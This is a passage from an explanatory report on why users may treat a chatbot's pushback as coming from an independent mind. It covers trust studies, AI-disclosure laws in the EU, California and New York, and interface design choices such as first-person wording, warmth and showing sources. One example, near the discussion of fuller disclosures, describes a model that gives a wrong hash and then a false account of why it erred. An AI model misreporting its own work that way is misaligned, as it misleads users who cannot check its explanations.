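People's reported trust did not match their behavior on the quiz. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a survey without the quiz would have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people more likely to follow its advice. Frequent users of companion apps and other social AI also rated ChatGPT as more conscious, yet they took its advice less often.

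The link with intelligence is harder to interpret. Rating a system highly for knowing and reasoning is close to predicting that it will answer correctly, so the rating may measure expected accuracy more than belief in a mind. Following the advice also wasn't a mistake on average, since the advice was right about half the time when it contradicted people. The analysis measured how much advice people took but didn't test whether those who saw more intelligence in the system were worse at rejecting bad advice.

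There is little evidence that seeing feelings or consciousness in a model leads people to misplace their trust in its factual advice. Expectations of competence, a warm manner and a lack of feedback explain more of the misplaced trust. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that seeing a capacity for emotion in a model may matter more when people want personal advice, such as on relationships or mental health, but they tested only advice about country populations. Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot that seemed to share people's feelings appeared more humanlike but no more trustworthy, which is weak evidence against this suggestion.

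None of these studies asked people whether they thought the model had reached its verdict independently of them. A user who thinks so has a reason to treat the model's agreement as a second opinion, even if they are certain it feels nothing.

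## Does telling users that they are talking to an AI correct the impression?

Lawmakers who worry about how people see chatbots have mostly responded by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This can correct the belief that the chatbot is human. The user with the business plan never believed that, and still has to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's "I don't think this will work."

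### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (Eduverse, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but only a few of the duties in Article 50. The other Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

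California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). New York's law on AI companions dates from 5 November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, writes in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that New York's law covers only systems that simulate a lasting human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking about feelings unprompted.

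| Law | Who must get a notice | What it must convey | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone to whom it isn't already obvious | The partner is an AI | By the first interaction |
| California's SB 243 (as signed in 2025), all users | Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human | No set interval |
| California's SB 243 (as signed in 2025), minors | Every user the company knows is a minor | The same, plus a reminder to take a break | At least every three hours |
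| New York's companion law | Users of AI companions | The partner is an AI, not a human | Every three hours in long conversations |

In the EU, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In California, people injured because a company broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Washington will require reminders every three hours, as New York does.

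In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notice rules (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*).

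### A law against opinions

New York has since gone well beyond notices. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any chatbot that can hold a general conversation, not only to companion chatbots. Companies may offer the banned features to adults only after checking their age. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

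The banned features include replies "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions" and flattering or sycophantic replies. If a 16-year-old asks about a plan to sell T-shirts at school, "I don't think this will work" could therefore be illegal, while "This plan is unlikely to work" is probably fine. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051*, would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me".

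If first-person wording helps make an objection seem like an act of will, this law, unlike a notice, deals with a cause of the impression. But changing the wording doesn't make the verdict more independent. An impersonal sentence can still restate the teenager's own fear that nobody will buy the T-shirts, and it may sound more like established fact than an opinion would.

### What a label leaves out

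The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that the notice is meant to help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. But the notice only has to convey the partner's "artificial, non-human nature". Someone who learns only this can't tell when the partner is likely to be right.

A notice that users are talking to an AI can't help them tell a good objection from a bad one, because the notice is the same for every reply. In the earlier invented example, an objection from the ordinary model was much better evidence of a flaw than one from the model told to be critical, but both models would carry the same label.

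The label might still make people more cautious in general, but that isn't always an improvement. Suppose again that a model objects to 100 decisions and is right about 70 of them. A user who always gives in is right 70 times. If a label makes the same user reject one objection in five at random, they will accept 56 good objections and reject 6 bad ones, so they will be right only 62 times. General caution would help if the model were usually wrong.

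A label also doesn't show whose interests shaped the reply. A landlord might offer a chatbot on his website that praises plans for shops in his empty buildings, and the words "You are talking to an AI" would still be true. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If a similar rule covered advice, someone planning to open a shop would learn that the chatbot was acting for the landlord.

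### What labels change

Experiments suggest that labels affect how people feel about a partner more than how much they rely on its advice. An AI label slightly reduced closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' trials, but the radiologists in *Annie, Are You Okay?* relied on labelled and unlabelled advice equally. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisors even though nearly everyone recognized it as an AI. That experiment didn't compare labelled with unlabelled advice from the same model, so it shows only that an AI can persuade people who know it is one.

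The rest of the conversation can also weaken the label's effect. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein found that humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including rapport and trust, according to a review of ethical work on humanlike chatbots by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026). A company can satisfy the EU rule with one notice at the start, and its chatbot can then send hundreds of replies with these cues.

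### The case for and against reminders

Repeating the notice could help people who missed it the first time. More than a third of the people recruited for Szczuka and colleagues' study misidentified whether their match was a human or an AI. Reminders might also help people who know they are talking to an AI but forget it during the conversation. Many of the companion users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said the conversation felt real until they stopped to think, and a reminder could prompt them to do so sooner.

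But a reminder every three hours may reach few of these people. California's rule applies to "continuing" interactions. If that means a single unbroken session, a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night will spend more than four and a half hours a week with it and never see the reminder.

People learn to ignore frequent reminders, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". In its guidelines, the Commission says that one prominent notice will usually be enough, but that periodic reminders are probably necessary for companion chatbots, for users in distress and for subjects such as health and finance. The guidelines also require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. This may work better than reminders on a timer, because the user would have a reason to read the notice when it appeared.

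A more serious objection is that reminders could hurt isolated users. Someone who writes to a companion chatbot at two in the morning because nobody else is awake may take "This chatbot is not human" to mean "You are alone". In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) similarly warn clinicians that correcting an attached user can make things worse if it threatens a source of meaning without replacing it.

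One reply is that reminders do harm because they offer nothing in place of the comfort they may take away. A better notice could suggest a person to call, and SB 243 already requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The comfort may also be smaller than it seems. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, three weeks of chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness. However, that average could hide a large benefit for a few very isolated people, who are the ones the objection is about.

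Settling this disagreement requires evidence that the label experiments described here don't provide. Most involved a single session, and none randomly assigned lonely people to get regular reminders or no reminders over several weeks. Such a trial would need to measure how people felt in the hours after a reminder as well as at the end, because one bad night might barely change a monthly average.

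### Knowing and experiencing

Brosnahan and Lipińska also try to explain why a disclaimer can fail even when someone reads and believes it. They make a philosophical argument without new data, and they assume that current chatbots have no conscious experience.

In ordinary life, a fluent reply that fits what a person has just said is a sign that someone is there. In Brosnahan and Lipińska's view, a chatbot gives the same sign even though no one is there. They call this conflict "ontological dissonance". Most people resolve it by treating the chatbot as a tool. But for someone who is lonely and already attached, leaving the conversation feels like losing a relationship, while staying means setting aside what they know. Brosnahan and Lipińska call this a double bind, a psychiatric term for a situation in which a person can't meet one demand without violating another.

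On this account, a disclaimer is just another message in the conversation. In one example, a user tells the model that it seems to understand them better than anyone. The model replies that it doesn't experience things the way people do, but it stays warm and attentive. The user then suggests that the model may be limited in what it is allowed to say, and so takes the disclaimer as a sign that someone is there who can't speak freely.

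Some users do reason this way. The companion users in Lee and colleagues' study who described their partners as "censored" explained unwelcome replies in a similar way. Knowing how a system works doesn't always remove the impression either, since some of the women who built their own companions still saw the companions as making choices.

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI may not necessarily conflict with experiencing it as an independent mind. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them the same length. That person doesn't feel trapped or distrust the measurement. Many of the Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed seem more like this person, or like people who cry at a film, than like people in a double bind.

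Brosnahan and Lipińska accept that most users are not in danger. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would still be hundreds of thousands of people. They note that the figure doesn't show whether the distress began before or after people used the chatbot. Their account may describe some of these cases well, but it gives little reason to think a typical user can't take in a disclaimer.

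Brosnahan and Lipińska also conclude that people typically experience a chatbot's resistance as "procedural rather than personal", which goes against the idea that pushback suggests an independent mind. Their reason is that a friend who disagrees with someone risks the friendship, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by refusing or correcting a user.

This fits refusals in stock wording, but not the people who described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone, or the woman who was heartbroken when her Replika said he wanted a vacation. It also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The user's experience depends on how an objection looks, not on what the system stands to lose by making it. If fluent language is enough to make a partner seem present when nobody is there, it should also be enough to make the partner seem to have something at stake.

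The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which users a disclaimer will fail to persuade. Brosnahan and Lipińska do say that leaving is hardest when there are fluent replies, unresolved doubt and emotional reinforcement. Researchers could measure people's attachment first, then randomly assign them to see a disclaimer or not. If the theory is right, the disclaimer should change the views of people who are not attached but have little effect on those who are, or even strengthen their belief that the chatbot is hiding something.

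### What should a model say about its own mind?

A notice that users are talking to an AI does not settle whether the AI feels anything. When a user asks, a model could deny having feelings, say that the question is unresolved, or decline to discuss it.

New York's new law bans chatbot replies to minors that suggest the chatbot experiences human emotions, and features that deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The law thus treats the absence of sentience as a fact. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old "Nobody knows whether I have feelings" could arguably break it. The Commission's guidelines require a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial, but not to take a position on consciousness.

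Companies disagree too. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only to extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration or dark fiction. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

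Suleyman's objection is about how training affects a model's behaviour, so even if he is right, it doesn't settle what a model should tell users. A company could ban cruelty to its models as a precaution and still train them to say nothing about feelings. But the ban itself may influence users, because someone who reads about it may well conclude that the company thinks its models can suffer.

A denial that the chatbot has a mind is easy to understand and avoids encouraging someone who is already attached. However, it claims more than anyone has established, and a devoted user may see it as censorship. Saying that the question is unsettled is more accurate, but a user who hopes for a yes may hear "it's an open question" as a modest yes. Saying nothing avoids both problems, but users are then left to judge from the chatbot's manner, which is usually warm.

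Telling people whether a chatbot has a mind may have little effect on how much mind they see in it. It made little difference in Banks and Li's experiment with a chatbot called "Jackie", but the groups were small, and people read the description before the chat instead of getting it from Jackie.

Whatever answer a model gives, its developers can train it to give a different one. The company could therefore usefully add a sentence, outside the conversation, explaining that it trained the model to answer this way. Users could then see the answer as company policy instead of a confession.

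### What a fuller disclosure could say

Knowing whether the model feels anything would not help the user with the business plan, because the model can be right about a shop either way. A more useful notice would describe the objection, and might read: "This reply is based on the sales forecast you provided. The model did not look anything up. The company running this service has told the model to be critical. The model raised the same objection in nine out of ten tests in which the plan was described as a competitor's."

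A user reading this would learn that an error in their forecast could have affected the verdict, and that the instructions make objections more common. The repeated test would suggest that the objection didn't depend on information about whose plan it was. It wouldn't show that the objection was correct, since a model can make the same mistake ten times. To show that, the notice would need to include how often similar objections had turned out to be right, which is feasible to track for factual corrections but very hard for business plans.

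This notice shouldn't come from the model's own account of what it did. In another of Brosnahan and Lipińska's examples, a user asked a model to calculate a hash, a code computed from a piece of data by a fixed procedure, and the model gave a wrong one. It first attributed the error to a mix-up with another hash in its "cache" and later said it had been "lazy and overconfident". Brosnahan and Lipińska treat this explanation as false, and the user had no way to check it. Software outside the model can record which sources the model opened and which instructions it received, and can run the repeated tests.

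Companies may resist showing a four-sentence notice, since their instructions can be commercially valuable and running a plan ten times costs more than running it once. Users might also ignore the notice as readily as a banner. It would make sense to show it only when someone asks why the model objected, or when a decision involves a lot of money.

The closest thing to a test of such a notice came at the end of Yun and colleagues' study, when the researchers showed participants the goals that had guided the chatbot Day. This changed how participants interpreted their conversations, though they still described what Day had "wanted". However, they saw the goals only after a month of chatting and had no advice to accept or reject.

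Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as machines also gave a fuller explanation, but it didn't lower people's ratings of the models' minds. The video described models in general and didn't explain where a particular reply came from.

A direct test may not exist yet. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies on the ethics of humanlike chatbots and found little empirical work linking observed effects to specific guidance for design or regulation. An experiment could use factual questions, so that researchers know which of the chatbot's objections are right, and show some people an ordinary AI label and others the fuller notice. The notice would have worked if the people who saw it accepted more of the right objections and fewer of the wrong ones, even if they still said the chatbot "thought" they were mistaken.

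## Which interface choices strengthen or weaken the impression?

Designers can put a notice beside a chatbot's reply, or change the reply itself, the name above it, the delay before it and what the chatbot remembers. Many of these choices affect how human the chatbot seems, but fewer help users judge whether its objection is right.

### What makes a reply seem human

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of humanlike expression in 395 replies from systems that people had described as humanlike or harmful.

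"I don't think this will work" fits at least four of the types. "I" suggests a sense of self, "think" suggests intelligence, and the whole sentence is both an opinion and a disagreement. DeVrio and colleagues argue that disagreement can seem human because it suggests the system can depart from a social script and isn't subservient to the user.

Replies that sound more like a machine can also fit the taxonomy. "I declined to do so, because that's against my rules" suggests someone who understands rules and chooses to follow them. Even "I'm just a language model!" suggests an ability to assess oneself. So a designer who replaces an opinion with a rule or a disclaimer may only be replacing one humanlike expression with another.

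DeVrio and colleagues did not measure how users react to these expressions. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked them what had made the chatbot seem human or not (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

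Yet when asked directly in a questionnaire, 75% of respondents rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious, far more than the low ratings in Colombatto and colleagues' US surveys would suggest. The five-point scale may have led people to give higher ratings, and people in countries such as Indonesia and Mexico found the chatbot more humanlike than people in the United States did. Still, few people seem to think about consciousness until a researcher brings it up.

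### Name, persona and warmth

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of the chatbot, which differed in presentation and sociability. The humanlike presentation had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, a casual tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. Sociability included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

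The humanlike presentation alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, sociability alone raised them by 0.18, and both together raised them by 0.39. Neither change significantly affected how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

Participants also played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), but engaged more with the most humanlike version during the chat (a difference of 0.25).

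This is good evidence that a chatbot can seem more human without people trusting it more, at least in a short chat about subjects like food. But the trust game measures whether people expect fair treatment, not whether they accept what a chatbot tells them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone led people to accept more wrong answers. The average may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design raised reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan humanlike design without the added warmth lowered it. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people per country saw each version.

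Warmth has clearer effects on how much feeling people see in a chatbot. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (*Can humans feel connected to AI?*, 2026) had 163 people chat freely with a chatbot for eight minutes. The researchers instructed it to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it at its default. People found the warm version more humanlike and empathetic than the other two, and felt closer to it. Dolan (*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, 2026) reports that people also thought the warm version more capable of experiencing emotions.

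The default version did about as well as the factual one. So at least for that model, adding warmth produced the effect, and making the default more factual would have changed little.

In a second experiment with 158 people, the chatbot asked either light or personal questions. Personal questions led people to reveal more about themselves. Those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. This resembles the feedback in the hyperpersonal model, which experiments with prewritten answers could not test. But the researchers did not control how much people revealed or how responsive they found the chatbot, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. The reported results concern social connection, not trust.

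Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner had a stronger effect on how humanlike it seemed when the topic was personal, such as relationship advice. A plan that someone has put their savings into may well count as personal.

Some designs let users create the chatbot's persona. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 people chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Those who had generated its picture felt more rapport with it, though this explained only about 4% of the variation in rapport. When the chatbot secretly imitated users' writing style, they were 0.35 standard deviations less satisfied and, oddly, thought it adapted to them less.

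In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues gave 60 people sliders for eight of a chatbot's personality traits, including subservience. Participants in this exploratory study saw the adjustable chatbot as more humanlike and reported greater trust. A slider could also remind users that a chatbot's readiness to object is a setting. Someone who has just turned subservience down has less reason to see the next objection as coming from an independent mind.

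### Choices that these experiments did not isolate

None of these experiments isolated the effect of first-person wording, typing indicators, memory, unprompted messages or the wording of refusals, so the evidence on each is indirect.

**First-person wording.** "I" is by far the most common sign of personhood in GPT-4o's replies, according to *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked people to mark humanlike wording, and the participants almost always took "I" to suggest a sense of self. But people who are looking for humanlike wording may notice an "I" they would normally overlook. The effect of this one word on trust remains unclear.

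**Delays and typing indicators.** A fast reply can reveal that a chatbot is a machine. One user in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a chatbot for menstrual health, said that "a human being couldn't type this fast". But in Lew and Walther's shoe shop, the representative seemed most competent when its replies were both quick and attentive. Slowing a chatbot down might therefore make it seem more human but less capable. Animated typing dots could also mislead users about why they are waiting, whereas a message such as "Checking the sales figures" would explain the delay if it were true.

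**Memory.** Volpato and colleagues' interviews link familiarity to trust but can't separate memory from other causes. Memory can also make an objection seem more thoughtful while making it less independent. If a user told the chatbot last month that they were worried about the rent, and it now objects to the rent, it may be repeating the user's own worry. A line such as "Based on your message of 3 May" would show the user where the objection came from.

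**Unprompted messages.** A chatbot that writes "I've been thinking about your shop" unprompted probably seems more willful than one that makes the same point when asked. Feng and colleagues inspected companion software and found that a timer can produce such a message. Labelling it "scheduled message" would show users what triggered it, but not why the model wrote those words.

A chatbot's refusal can sound like a personal principle ("I won't write fake reviews") or a company policy ("This service doesn't write fake reviews"). Interviews suggest that users respond differently to the two, but an experiment to test this would need to use the same request and change only the wording.

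### Making chatbots sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also asked 350 US participants to rewrite chatbot replies so that they seemed less human. They combined these rewrites with ideas from 20 earlier papers and identified 28 kinds of edit, such as removing "I" or adding sources. Only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed edits to a system's output had tested whether the edits made it seem less human.

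Some edits obviously fail. For example, one participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that it had a childhood.

Participants also removed advice, expressions of uncertainty, statements about the system's limits and information nobody had asked for, and these changes would make an objection less useful. If the user with the business plan asked only whether the logo looks professional, a chatbot that never volunteers information would approve the logo without mentioning that the plan needs 40 customers a day in a town of 900 people.

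Less humanlike wording can also soften pushback until it no longer corrects anything. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples replaces advice to avoid ice cream with a remark that people's tastes differ. The equivalent for a business plan would be "Shops vary in how many customers they attract", which is true but doesn't help the user. None of these experiments measured how many errors remain uncorrected when a chatbot softens its objections.

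*HumT DumT* (2025) describes a training method that made a model's tone less humanlike without reducing its performance. People preferred the new replies because they were more informative for their length and less misleading about what a model can do. Users saw phrases such as "happy to help" as padding.

This seems to conflict with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, in which 76% of people said they would like AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used. But they were answering a general question about future AI, and someone can like the idea of a more humanlike assistant and still choose the less chatty of two answers.

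### Four versions of the same objection

The table shows four ways to write the objection to the business plan. The facts and counts in them are invented.

| Version | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think this will work." | The verdict | The reasons and how firm the verdict is |
| "The plan needs 40 customers a day. The town has 900 people [link to census], and the nearest city has three similar shops [link to map]." | Facts that the user can check | Who chose these facts, and what they left out |
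| "Company rule: this service does not endorse plans that rely on unverified sales forecasts." | Who made the decision, and that it applies to everyone | Whether this plan is any good |
| "The model assessed this plan ten times and objected seven times, mainly because of customer numbers." | How much the verdict varies by chance | Mistakes that affect all ten assessments |

The first version is the easiest to understand, and "I don't think" at least presents the verdict as a judgment that could be wrong. But it gives the user nothing to check, so they can only decide whether to trust the chatbot.

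The second version is less direct, so a user might not realize that the chatbot is advising against the shop. It may need a plain conclusion such as "These figures make the plan unlikely to succeed." Impersonal wording can also seem cold, which may be one reason people trusted Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot less than the ordinary one.

The links may matter more than the impersonal style. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with replies from "Theta", a fictitious model that was right half the time. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources or both.

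| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, but adding an explanation removed most of this protection against wrong answers. The second version of the objection is therefore risky without its links, because fluent reasons can persuade people of a false conclusion.

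When Theta gave sources but no explanation, people still accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them, though more careful people may also be more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links might only make a bad answer look well researched. Kim and colleagues also used factual questions, and while an official source can confirm a town's population, it can't confirm whether residents will want what the shop sells.

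The third version is honest only if the company has such a rule. If the model objected because it found a problem with the plan, calling the objection a rule would hide the problem from the user. This format suits refusals better than advice. A user who reads "Company rule: no fake reviews" knows that arguing with the chatbot is pointless and that the refusal isn't a judgment of the shop.

The fourth version shows users that chance affects the model's answers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question, in varying order. Participants rated the model after each. The study found no significant difference in trust or in how humanlike the model seemed, but 19 people are too few to rule out a difference.

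In interviews, participants interpreted the ten answers very differently. One said seeing many different answers made them think the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the variety lifelike, and a third pointed out that a person asked ten times would also vary the details. Showing several answers may make a model seem less reliable to some people and more human to others.

When the answers agreed, some participants assumed the answers were correct, and one said they wouldn't even check Google. But a user who went with the majority would have been wrong on one question, a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so can't have an elder brother.

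The model objected to the business plan in seven of ten assessments, but ten is a small sample, and the model's underlying rate of objection could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The count also doesn't mean that the plan has a 70% chance of failing, since a model told to be critical might object just as often to a good plan.

The company could make the count more useful by adding a comparison, such as "The model objects to a typical plan two times out of ten." The user would then know that this plan draws far more objections than most. If the typical figure were seven, the user would learn little about their plan from the objection.

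### The debate over humanlike design

The case for humanlike design is that many people want it and it may comfort some of them. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments in which companion chatbots reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on loneliness after three weeks, so the relief may not last. A warm manner may also help people who would be too embarrassed to show a weak business plan to anyone else.

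Schimmelpfennig and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions on humanlike design because in their experiment it did not produce the excessive trust that critics fear. They did this work at Google, which sells chatbots, but they released their data and found effects in some countries that would worry a designer. Their argument is reasonable for everyday conversation, but they acknowledge that it may not hold for medical or financial advice or for someone in a crisis.

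In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show the outward signs of consciousness, whether or not they are conscious. He thought that developers could soon build one by combining existing abilities such as fluent language, memory and an empathetic personality, and that many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights.

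Volpato and colleagues describe similar warnings from philosophers and add a concern about autonomy. People who see a great deal of agency in an AI may feel they are acting on its decision when they are acting on their own interpretation of its words. For example, someone who abandons a shop because "the AI decided against it" has given up a choice that was theirs.

Humanlike design did not make the chatbot seem more conscious in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment, which counts somewhat against Suleyman's prediction. But Suleyman was describing systems that remember their users and claim to have experiences, whereas the researchers had instructed this chatbot not to claim human characteristics. The experiment shows that a name, a casual tone and some warmth are not enough to have this effect in a conversation of a few minutes. It did not test long-term use, such as a year with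 a companion that says it missed the user.

### Moving away from chat

Designers could also stop using conversation as the default. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chat format itself causes some of the problems. A search engine returns several sources for the user to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions as formulas. A chatbot usually gives one finished answer, and the polite back-and-forth makes users less likely to see it as open to dispute. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a wider range of tools designed for particular tasks.

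For the business plan, such a tool could list every assumption and mark which ones came from the user. If the user changed 40 customers a day to 15, the tool would immediately show the effect on profit. The user could see why the plan fails, and no one would seem to be judging them.

However, the tool could test only the assumptions its designers had thought to include, whereas a chatbot might point out that the planned opening date falls during roadworks. A language model could put such remarks in notes beside the relevant figures, which would keep some of the flexibility of chat without a conversation.

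Removing the conversation would probably reduce the chatbot's influence, both good and bad. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a one-line hint. People given hints were harder to mislead but no better at judging, because they couldn't tell right hints from wrong ones.

People can see a mind in software even when its interface is plain. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes a translation tool with no persona or overt social cues. Users who found the tool more intelligent credited it with more understanding, anticipation and planning, and those who credited it with more of these abilities also trusted it more. The study had no humanlike version for comparison, and its measures of trust and of these mental abilities overlapped considerably. Still, it suggests that competent work can be enough to make software seem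 to think.

### What would help users judge an objection

Showing accurate sources has the best experimental support, because it changed people's responses to right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation or highlighting them, so users see the evidence before a persuasive argument. Comparison rates and labels for company rules are promising but need testing. Unlike a change of tone, both would give users information about where an objection came from.

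Removing the name, the human emoji and the word "I" would probably make a chatbot seem less human, but there is little evidence that it would help anyone recognize a bad objection. There is a better case for reducing warmth when people are checking facts, since a friendly tone made them accept more wrong answers. For someone who wants company, reducing warmth could take away most of the companionship they came for.

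A chatbot's sentence can be both humanlike and checkable. For example, "I don't think this will work, because the plan needs 40 customers a day and the town has 900 people", with a link to the census, states the objection clearly and gives evidence for it. An experiment could compare this with an impersonal version that gives the same facts and links. If people judged the objection equally well in both versions, designers could keep the "I" and focus on the sources.
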